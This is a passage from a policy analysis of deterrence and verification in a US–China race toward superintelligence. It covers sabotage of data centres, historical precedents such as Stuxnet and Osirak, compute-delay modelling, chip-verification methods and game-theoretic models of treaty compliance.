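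Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax safeguards if others did. Companies once held some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. The collection's editors ask whether the same competition would also make companies and governments less willing to be open.

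Kreps makes a good case for transparency, but a weaker one for speed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years after both superpowers had the bomb. AGI's arrival might not end the confusion about AI either, because governments would still have to guess how soon it could lead to superintelligence. A government that feared subjugation would probably become more frightened if its rival sped up.

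Kreps's argument is still a useful warning for supporters of slow joint development. She expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, and a slowdown could keep governments in the dangerous period for longer. That would be a serious problem if they hid their progress, but slowing down under inspection would give them most of the transparency she wants.

### What changes when the limits are in writing

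A written agreement would solve much of the red-line problem. It could specify how large a training run may be and where it may take place, so that exceeding the limit even slightly would be a violation. The states would also consent to inspections, which avoids MIRI's circularity problem. Because they would have agreed in advance to some form of enforcement, the threat of sabotage would still be coercive but no longer unilateral. Salami slicing could return if the agreement allowed the limits to rise and one state kept pressing for larger increases.

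The evidence would be less uncertain. Inspectors could check whether a suspicious data centre was breaking the rules, and officials could ask about an accident before blaming a rival. A confirmed violation would also reveal more about a state's intentions than a large data centre does today. IAPS considers verification crucial to making such an arrangement last, because states that doubt their rivals' compliance will be tempted to cheat first.

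Secret preparations would remain a problem if the parties relied on covert sabotage. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on how to enforce the agreement, for example with Plan A's encrypted messages that keep each country's chips running. States outside the agreement could still build AI or attack the members' projects, and hackers could still try to make it look as if one member had attacked another.

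The agreement would do least to reduce the risk of nuclear war. A government that confirmed a violation would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, and the violator could retaliate despite having promised not to. That promise might lower *w*, the chance that an attack starts a war, but the promise would be hardest to trust when the violator thought it was close to a decisive advantage.

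## Whether sabotage would stop or only delay a rival's project

Every arrangement described so far assumes to some degree that an attack on a rival's AI project would work. No state is publicly known to have attacked a leading AI project. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and from Iran's attacks on data centres in 2026.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The best-known case of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. In 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Iran might have lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are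 Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that it had achieved much less. Iran replaced the machines within months, and Natanz enriched more uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

An AI developer might recover from similar sabotage even faster than Iran did. Iran had to install new centrifuges, but AI developers regularly save copies of a model during training and could return to the last good one. The saboteur would gain most if the developers spent months blaming their own mistakes for the failures.

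In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs, but the attack did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The attack also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 staff and $400 million to 7,000 staff and $10 billion. Some of Hamza's other claims about Iraqi weapons turned out to be wrong, so these figures may be too high.

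An attack on China's AI could backfire in the same way. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI development as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. An American attack would give Chinese leaders a strong reason to make AGI their goal. The paper recommends that Washington run an exercise on how, and at what point, it could prevent China from building AGI. Given what followed the Osirak strike, it would be sensible for the exercise to cover the decade after an attack too.

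Attackers may not know how much time they have gained. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and President Trump said the bombs had "obliterated" them. A leaked early assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The head of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, who runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors could no longer verify the location of Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel began another offensive against Iran on 28 February 2026.

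A trained AI model would be even harder to account for than the uranium, because it is a set of files that can be copied. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model's files if it wanted to. A developer that kept its own copies in several places would lose hardware in an attack, but not the model or what its researchers knew. The attacker, unsure what had survived, might feel it had to attack again.

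### Data centres in recent wars

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A third strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

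AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The March attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. The damage could last even if the buildings stayed standing, because fires, flooding from fire-suppression systems, and cooling failures also ruined equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Tom's Hardware also warned that a chip shortage could slow the repairs.

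More than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover anything held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. In Bahrain, AWS began telling customers to leave after the first zone was damaged in March, and most did so before the second failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

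The attacks are good evidence that drones can disable large data centres for a long time, and that software survives if its owner keeps copies elsewhere. They are weak evidence about whether such an attack would start a war, because Iran was already fighting the United States. The sites were also ordinary cloud data centres, which are much smaller than the ones companies use to train leading AI models.

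Cyberattacks can also do damage on this scale, but there are fewer known cases. War on the Rocks cites a report that Ukrainian hackers destroyed 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data centre in April 2024, disrupting aerospace, oil and telecommunications companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* that such successes are rare, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. This is a problem for supporters of MAIM, who want states to rely on cyberattacks so that they never need missiles.

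### How long the loss of compute would delay AI

A country that loses data centres can build more, and AI companies are adding compute so fast that even a very destructive attack may not set them back far. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and will add 200 more over the next year. If an attack destroys 90 of the 100 but construction continues as planned, the country is back to 100 units in under six months and has 210 after a year, instead of 300.

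A quantitative model from July 2026 applies this reasoning to the United States and China. It combines forecasts of each country's compute with estimates of how compute speeds up the search for better algorithms, and calculates how long an attack would delay each country in building superintelligence. Overall, it estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. In the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of at most three years.

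In the model, destroying even 90 percent of a country's existing compute has little effect on the timeline. Destroying the factories that make advanced chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, because most of the compute a country will ever use does not exist yet. But attacking the factories works best early, while there is little evidence that superintelligence is coming. By the time the evidence is strong, developers have already installed most of the chips they need. An attacker could cause a longer delay by destroying new data centres as they opened, but it would have to keep attacking a nuclear power indefinitely.

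The victim could also shift its surviving compute to AI research. Much of a country's compute serves customers or belongs to companies that are behind in the race. If the government gave nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading company for research, that would almost cancel out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip factories. After a weaker attack, the leading company could have more compute for research than before, so a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might speed it up instead.

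In the model, China's threat of sabotage is much weaker than the United States'. An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites to cause a delay of years. China would have more targets to hit than the United States would, and its forces are less able to operate far from home. China also depends on imported chips, some of them smuggled, so attacking the factories that supply American companies would hurt China too. MAIM requires each state to be able to stop the other, but on these estimates China might struggle to stop the United States with physical attacks.

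These numbers depend on the victim still spending as planned. After losing several data centres, private investors and insurers might refuse to back another, and the delay would then be longer unless the government replaced their money. The model also leaves out cyberattacks, sanctions and any other pressure that does not destroy compute. Nobody has comparable estimates for those, so the milder forms of sabotage preferred under MAIM could be much more or much less effective than destroying compute.

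Better algorithms would shorten the delay too. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a tenth as much would be enough after just over two years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly after an attack, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

### What makes a project harder or easier to stop

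The UAE had planned to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026, anonymous sources told Reuters that it would now probably spread the data centres across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reported that officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and sites underground or inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was going ahead as planned.

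Hendrycks and Khoja expected companies in a race to put speed before protection. The first phase of the UAE campus fits that expectation, since construction continues near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked. But the plans for the rest of the campus changed within months of the first strikes. Other governments might react as quickly if a rival started attacking data centres.

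Spreading data centres out makes it harder to train AI, because chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect advances in training across many sites to reduce this problem. They also expect AI to help defend against cyberattacks by finding and fixing software flaws. But AI could also help attackers find the same flaws, and nobody knows yet which side will benefit more.

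For now, AI companies are mostly building larger targets. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College describe planned campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana. A site that size cannot move and depends on outside power and water. Friedman, though sceptical of Plan A, agrees that large data centres, chip factories and power infrastructure are easier to observe than ordinary software development. The few factories that make the most advanced chips would also take years to replace.

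Sabotage can therefore do the most damage now, when governments are least likely to think it is justified. If they wait for convincing evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence, the rival may already have enough chips, better protection and algorithms that need less compute.

### How much delay is enough

A delay of one to three years could be enough to stop a state from gaining a decisive advantage, because the saboteur only has to delay the leader by more than its lead. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, an attack that delayed American AI by a year could put China ahead. But the United States would probably attack Chinese data centres in return, and China has fewer of them, so it would take fewer losses to leave it unable to compete.

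The same delay would not be enough for a long slowdown. Plan A allows about ten years for alignment, so states relying on sabotage would have to attack each other repeatedly while both became harder to stop. Those years would also be less useful for safety research than years under an agreement. A government whose data centres had just been bombed would probably move its AI research into secret, protected facilities under military control, and might use its best AI to prevent the next attack.

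A determined state would therefore accept the losses from sabotage and keep going. If it can rebuild and try again, *s* in the formula for MAIM, the chance that sabotage stops its bid, is low however much each attack destroys. Sabotage still raises *C*, the cost of trying, and it lowers *B*, the gain from success, if the rival catches up in the meantime. This could deter a government that was unsure whether superintelligence was worth the effort, but it is less likely to deter one that still expected to dominate the world a few years later than planned.

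### Data centres as hostages

Mutually assured compute destruction can work even if a rival could eventually rebuild, because it relies on each government being unwilling to lose the compute it already has. Plan A puts that compute where the other side can easily destroy it.

Friedman objects that exposed data centres would tempt someone to seize them or strike first, and that a government might destroy them because of a false alarm. He contrasts them with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, which allow a government to wait and find out whether a warning is real.

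This comparison is partly misleading. During the Cold War, each superpower hid or protected the missiles it relied on for retaliation, while its cities were exposed. The cities served as hostages, and their exposure did not force either side to fire early. A data centre under Plan A is more like a city than a missile. Each country's ability to destroy the other's data centres has to survive an attack, but neither country has to keep that ability inside a data centre.

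A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is about to attack, and *q* the chance that its retaliation would succeed if it were attacked first. Suppose that a surprise attack always works and that a government cares only about keeping its own data centres. It keeps them with probability 1 − *p* if it waits, and with probability 1 − *q* if it strikes first. Striking first is better only if

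*p* > *q*.

If a government's retaliation is 95 percent reliable, it has to be more than 95 percent sure that an attack is coming before striking first makes sense, but if retaliation works only half the time, just over 50 percent is enough. The risk of a wider war would raise both thresholds. Plan A would put American data centres next to China and Chinese ones next to the United States, which makes retaliation easier for both and gives each more reason to wait.

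A government that wants to get ahead of its rival has a different calculation. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 units of exposed compute and 10 units in a protected reserve, except in the last row, where A has 50 in reserve and B has 5. A strikes first and destroys or captures all of B's exposed compute:

| Situation | Compute before (A, B) | Compute after (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| B's retaliation always works | 110, 110 | 10, 10 |
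| B's retaliation works half the time | 110, 110 | 60 on average, 10 |
| B's retaliation always works, but A captures half of B's exposed compute intact | 110, 110 | 60, 10 |
| B's retaliation always works, but A has a larger reserve | 150, 105 | 50, 5 |

Country A always ends up with less compute than it had, so a government that mainly wants the benefits of AI has no reason to strike first. But A ends up further ahead of B in every row except the first. For neither country to gain in any sense, retaliation must be certain, working chips must be impossible to capture, and the reserves must be about equal.

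Plan A does not meet the last condition. Each country's reserve matches the compute it had before the deal, so a mutual attack would restore the United States' roughly tenfold lead in compute, even if China retaliated perfectly. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. But the United States would have to give up nearly all of its compute to regain this lead, which would make sense only if it believed, perhaps because of a false alarm, that the deal was about to collapse anyway.

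Equal reserves would remove the temptation to strike first, but they would require the United States to give up its lead permanently. Making both countries' data centres impossible to destroy would also remove that temptation, but then neither country could stop the other from breaking the agreement.

Friedman's argument about seizure is stronger. A country might capture a data centre and use it to build superintelligence, which it could not do with a city. Vogt and Kollars already think that data centres in southern Taiwan could give China a reason to seize that part of the island. Under Plan A, the owner would have to destroy its own chips before the rival reached them, so it might panic over harmless troop movements and destroy them. Chips that needed regular permission from both governments would be less tempting to seize, since a captor could not run them alone.

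The encrypted "continue" messages could also make a false alarm less harmful. A government that was worried but unsure could shut down the rival's chips by withholding its messages, then restart the chips if inspectors found nothing wrong, whereas it could not undo a missile strike. But the rival would probably shut down the first government's chips in reply, and both governments would then have to believe that the shutdown was not the first step of an attack.

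The war in the Gulf revealed two further problems with placing data centres in other countries as hostages. The data centres that Iran attacked were American property on Emirati and Bahraini soil, much as American data centres would be in Mongolia under Plan A. A country outside the agreement could attack the ones in Mongolia too, and the United States might blame China. The UAE's response also suggests that host countries may not want to leave the data centres exposed. If Canada or Mongolia insisted on air defences to protect its own people, those defences would weaken the threat that the agreement relies on.

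## Whether cheating would be seen in time

A government can respond to a breakout only if it notices one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes an American assessment from May 1989, before the United States resumed talks with the Soviet Union on the first START treaty. The assessment distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Rivals that agreed to hold back AI would have to do all three.

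### How much cheating a treaty can afford to miss

American negotiators had been demanding nearly perfect verification. In a June 1989 briefing, the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told President George H. W. Bush that the United States could instead aim to detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond, and accept that it would miss some smaller violations (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1989–1992, Volume XXXI, START I, 1989–1991*). The United States has used much the same standard to judge whether a treaty is "effectively verifiable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011).

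How much cheating is significant depends partly on how much each side may keep. In the briefing's example, an extra 500 weapons would probably make little difference if both sides had 10,000, but might matter if both had 1,000. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying START* was optimistic because both superpowers would keep such large arsenals that only large-scale cheating would matter, which would be easy to detect.

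The same reasoning seems to favour Plan A, with its growing stock of declared compute, over a halt. But a hidden AI project might not need to match the declared ones. If it set off an intelligence explosion while everyone else stayed under a ceiling, a small share of the world's chips could be enough. Nobody knows how small that share would be, and better algorithms would reduce it.

A complying state has to detect a breakout and respond before it becomes decisive. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's earlier progress came from learning what the leader had discovered. If the leader needed three months to restart its research, it would have less than nine months to notice the cheating. That time gets shorter as both countries add compute.

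Detection is also partly luck. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project, they would have a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year, but only a 19 percent chance within the two months that Plan A allows for the last step to superintelligence. Deterrence may not need near-certain detection, but monitoring that works well early in an agreement could be far too slow once both countries have expert-level AI.

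### What a rival can miss from outside

Under MAIM without a treaty, governments would depend mainly on spying. Jason Ross Arnold, the political scientist who wrote the AI Frontiers essay on observability, thinks they would focus too much on compute, chips and data centres. These are relatively easy to track but may be weak evidence of how close a state is to superintelligence. A better algorithm, a new model design or a way of learning from less data could matter just as much, and none of these would necessarily show up in satellite images.

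Arnold's main example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek spent considerably less on it than American companies spent on comparable models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them. This is good evidence that a government can misjudge how efficiently a rival uses its chips, but weaker evidence that a state could reach superintelligence unnoticed, because DeepSeek was catching up with the American companies and released the model itself.

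Hardware can also cause false alarms. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and prepares to sabotage it. Another example shows the opposite error, in which American spies miss a powerful new model design and Washington does nothing.

One government would have better information than the other. China would have to watch at least a dozen American companies that develop frontier AI, some at several sites, but security at even the largest is poor and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the state. Foreigners can learn something about these companies' finished work from the many models they publish, but less about their work in progress. If Arnold is right, the United States would have to decide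 whether to commit sabotage with worse evidence than China would have.

More spying might not expose cheating in time. An agency that can monitor a rival's research can usually steal it too, so the rival has good reason to shut the agency out. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress. Arnold expects extreme secrecy when so much is at stake, so a rival's progress might be hardest to track when governments most need to know about it.

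Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, as they do to other warnings about escalation. They also expect an intelligence explosion to be slow enough for rivals to react, whereas Arnold worries about one that might take days or less. Hendrycks and Khoja say that research on verifying where chips are, and on using AI to help inspect data centres, is early but promising.

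This answers the charge that MAIM makes governments blind, but not Arnold's practical objection, because a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't spotted, and it can't inspect a data centre without the owner's permission. Arnold's remedy is for governments to track algorithms, talent and energy as well as hardware, but an outsider will also struggle to learn about a company's unpublished algorithms without a source inside the company.

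A treaty could make some of the spying legitimate. In several Cold War treaties, the parties promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that their rivals used for verification, or deliberately hide things from them. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI points out that states kept the right to block spying on anything the treaties did not cover, which made the boundary between protected and unprotected spying very sensitive. An AI treaty could protect satellites in the same way, but it is harder to imagine one that protected a foreign agent working at an AI company.

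### What inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job in two. They have to check that declared AI work follows the rules, and that nobody is doing large-scale work in secret. By large-scale, Baker and colleagues mean work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They think rivals could eventually verify both, but no single method is enough today:

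| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | A large site and roughly how heavily its owner uses it | What the chips are computing |
| Chip registers and counts | How many chips each owner has, and where | How owners use them, and chips that nobody registered |
| Data centre inspections | That declared chips and monitoring equipment are in place | Work at other sites |
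| Records of training runs | Whether a declared run followed the rules | Runs that nobody declared |
| Devices in or attached to chips | What work the chips have done | Chips without the devices, and undetected tampering |
| Human sources | Any kind of violation, including a hidden site | Projects whose staff stay silent |

Chip counting most closely resembles what the superpowers did with missiles. In 1989, American officials discussed fencing off some Soviet missile factories and counting the missiles that left through the gate. This was expensive, and watching more factories would deter cheating more but also cost more. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so watching them might be easier than watching missile factories was.

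Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They expect small amounts of compute to escape it, but doubt that this would matter for the most powerful models. Chips sold before the register exists are a bigger problem. Plan A estimates that 98.5 percent of them would be found, but nobody can test that estimate until the search begins.

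Counting chips does not show what they are doing, so inspectors would also need records of training. A developer could declare a training run and give the inspectors enough information to repeat parts of it on computers that both governments trust. If the results matched, the run probably happened as described. The inspectors could then add up the computation needed for all the declared work and compare the total with how much the data centre did, estimated from measurements such as its power use. A gap would mean either that the chips had done undeclared work or that they had run less efficiently than expected.

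Neither part of this check is ready. Baker and colleagues' list of open problems includes predicting how much power a given piece of AI work should use and recognising code and data designed to fool the inspectors.

Even a small percentage error could be serious at a large enough scale. An estimate accurate to within 5 percent could be off by the work of 1,000 chips at a site with 20,000. Across 10 million chips, it could be off by the work of 500,000, far more than the thousands that Baker and colleagues want to be able to detect. Errors at different sites might partly cancel out, but the accounting would still have to become more accurate as the declared stock grew. Plan A's growing compute therefore makes a given hidden stockpile less important, but it also makes secret work inside the declared data centres harder to rule out.

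Devices in or attached to the chips could monitor their work more closely. Some would read the data passing between chips and could be fitted to existing hardware, although the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment. Others would be part of the chip and record what it does. Aarne and Petrie propose a tamper-resistant processor that could verify what an AI chip had done and restrict what it did next.

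Both governments would have to trust such a device, but each would suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency did this to two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals design the device together and justify every choice. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could make its own processor, and the chip would lock unless the two processors agreed. Using two processors might double the added cost, from about 5 percent to 10 percent. Each country could also build the protective casing for the other's chips, since it would want to keep the other from opening it.

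Inspectors would still need to make sure that factories built the devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random one in every thousand. If a country slipped *n* compromised devices into production, and testing always exposed them, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999*ⁿ*.

The chance of detection is 63 percent for 1,000 devices and more than 99 percent for 5,000, but only about 1 percent for 10. Random testing is therefore good protection against a large secret training project but poor protection against the theft of a model, for which Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device might be enough.

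Whistleblower programmes and interviews can reveal violations that instruments miss. They need little new technology, so Baker and colleagues expect them to be available soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose each person who knew about a secret project had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one would report it that year is about 99 percent if 500 people know, but only 18 percent if 20 do. As AI does more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, so whistleblowers may become less useful as the danger grows. They would also be rarer in a country that punished them harshly.

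Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: devices built into chips, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Combining them should make cheating in a declared data centre very difficult. Fewer layers would cover a hidden site, because a device attached to a registered chip provides no information about an unregistered one. Inspectors would then depend much more on chip registers, intelligence and people willing to talk.

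Verification technology has not been ready for long-term use against a determined state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left tamper-proof hardware for future research, along with red-teaming, in which experts try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed both as open challenges. They thought states could probably get around the technical layers of verification until researchers made substantial progress.

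Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of their system could spread relatively quickly, but reaching very high confidence would take longer. Plan A's schedule of one or two years is therefore more believable for its first freeze than for the later stages, when inspectors have to follow new training runs.

### Deciding whether a violation matters

Inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations without showing that the resulting model was safe. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because someone still has to choose technical rules that prevent the danger. A run slightly over the limit could be harmless or the start of a breakout.

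The Americans found it difficult to judge the military risk of cheating even with missiles. Scowcroft's briefing called for a risk assessment of each kind of cheating and described the Joint Chiefs of Staff as best placed to make them, but said the Chiefs had shown "great difficulty" with such judgements before. Governments have much less experience with advanced AI, and they might have only weeks to decide.

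Negotiators can make violations easier to recognise by choosing simpler rules. The United States could not reliably tell a conventional ground-launched cruise missile from a nuclear one, so the superpowers banned both in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The equivalent for AI would be to ban all training above a certain size, as the MIRI draft does, instead of only training that produces dangerous models. Such a ban would also stop harmless projects.

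In the START talks, the Americans proposed to exempt longer-range conventional cruise missiles because they wanted to keep their own, even though they could not verify which missiles were conventional. Governments could easily make the same choice about military AI.

Negotiators can also limit what a state would gain from a violation that inspectors miss. In 1989 some officials wanted to allow mobile missiles with one warhead but ban those with several, because each undetected missile could otherwise add ten warheads to the Soviet arsenal. Keeping all AI well below expert level would similarly make a stolen model or a hidden data centre less dangerous. But Plan A accepts a larger risk from each missed violation, because its safety research needs expert-level AI.

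A state might try to gain time by refusing inspectors entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so the accuser would not have to prove what was inside. This would at least settle who had broken the rules.

### When inspection creates a target

According to Gan's summary of *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, one reason rivals seldom reach agreements of this kind is that the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten the inspected state's security. Inspectors with too little access can't rule out cheating, but too much access may give the rival a military advantage worth more than the agreement.

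Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values an AI agreement at 10 and wants at least a 60 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. Counting chips exposes little and harms security by only 2, but it catches only 20 percent of breakouts. Full access to computer code and military sites catches 90 percent but harms security by 14. Neither arrangement is acceptable, so the two countries can agree only if they find something in between, such as a system that catches 60 percent and harms security by 7.

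Mobile missiles posed this problem in 1989. A missile on a truck or train could survive a surprise attack because the enemy did not know where it was, but that would also make it hard for inspectors to count. Scowcroft's briefing warned that making these missiles easier to detect would also make them easier to attack. The United States was proposing to ban them while planning to build two kinds of its own.

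Inspections of suspicious sites had a similar drawback. Soviet inspectors could have asked to enter CIA headquarters or the B-2 stealth bomber factory. If the United States had put those sites off limits, it would have had to let the Soviets exclude sites too, and would then have been less sure they were not cheating.

Inspectors would learn where chips were and perhaps how a site got its power and who guarded it. Their government could then threaten the site more credibly if the other country broke the agreement. It could also use this knowledge in a war over something else, such as Taiwan. Inspection would reveal little new about the location of the largest data centres, which already show up in satellite images. It would reveal much more about smaller sites, military facilities and the inside of any building.

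Under both MAIM and Plan A, rivals need to be able to reach each other's main data centres, so some of this exposure is useful to them. It is also permanent, because a government can expel the inspectors if the agreement collapses but can't take back what they know.

Technology could reduce some of the risk of inspection. Baker and colleagues want devices to analyse data confidentially, so that inspectors learn whether a developer complied without seeing its models, data or code. That would help prevent theft, but it would not hide the building. Equipment that can also switch chips off could be abused, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This safeguard conflicts with Plan A's "continue" messages, because China could not credibly threaten to shut down American chips if it needed American approval.

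The exposure might also be unequal. If China already knows more about American AI than the United States knows about Chinese AI, as Arnold believes, Washington would learn more from formal inspections than Beijing would. China would be giving up more secrecy and might want something in return. Gan's model includes only the resources that countries spend on monitoring, not the security risks of exposure, so real governments may tolerate less monitoring than the model implies.

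*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the United States might not need international cooperation if export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved its lead. But without cooperation, China would have to guess what American companies were doing, which would make it more likely to attack by mistake.

Plan A's reserve chips pose a problem similar to that of mobile missiles, because each country keeps them out of the other's reach while inspectors try to account for nearly every chip in the world. Inspecting the reserve would reveal its location to the rival, but without inspections the rival couldn't tell it from a secret AI project. *Verifying START* predicted that the treaty's combination of measures would make it possible to count mobile missiles, so a compromise on reserve chips may be possible too. For example, a device could confirm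 that the chips were switched off without revealing their location, but both governments would have to trust it.

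## Whether the agreement still pays as computing power grows

Inspectors can tell a government what its rival is doing now, but not what the rival will want to do in two years, when both countries have much more compute and a secret project could succeed much faster. A government that is sure its rival is complying today might still cheat first because it expects the rival to cheat later.

### Why rivals can fail to keep a deal that suits both

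Wars between rational governments are hard to explain, because fighting destroys things they could have shared. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that under very broad conditions, both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is that each side knows things about its own strength that would put it at a disadvantage if revealed. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

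The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power grows. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of war to this problem, including preventive wars and wars over territory that would strengthen whoever held it. In each case the danger comes from a large, rapid shift in power. Knowing more about the rival may not prevent war. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted.

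A made-up example shows why the speed of the shift matters. Suppose countries A and B share an income of 1 a year for ten years. If they fought now, each would have a 50 percent chance of winning, and the winner would take everything, but the war would destroy a fifth of the income. Each country's expected income from fighting is therefore 0.4 a year, or 4 in total. An equal split would give each country 5, so both should prefer peace.

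Now suppose that A's chance of winning will fall to 10 percent next year. From then on, fighting would be worth only 0.08 a year to A, so B could offer A only that much. Even if B gave A all of this year's income, A would get 1 + 9 × 0.08 = 1.72 over the ten years, which is less than it would get by attacking now. B would willingly promise A half the income for ten years, but A knows that B could break the promise next year.

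If A's chance of winning fell by only five percentage points next year, fighting then would still be worth 0.36 a year to A. B could keep the peace by giving A 0.76 of this year's income, since 0.76 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.

A state that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first is in A's position and can either attack the rival's project or break out itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence.

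A slowdown is meant to remove this pressure by preventing a sudden shift in power. But even if neither country's AI improves, each can add chips that would make a later breakout faster. Gan observes that the visible gap between the countries is therefore a poor measure of how long they have to respond.

Powell also describes how a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Monitoring an AI agreement is also a recurring cost, and in Gan's model that cost rises as the response window shrinks.

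### How long cooperation pays in Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each can comply or secretly advance. Their payoffs, before the cost of monitoring, are:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
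| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

Gan gets these numbers by valuing survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. The countries expect to split control equally, for 2 each, unless one breaks out and takes all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation, in which both pause, is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

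If monitors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts its own AI development without sabotaging anything, and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret project, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that nobody exposes the project in time is e^(−*mw*), so complying is at least as good as cheating if

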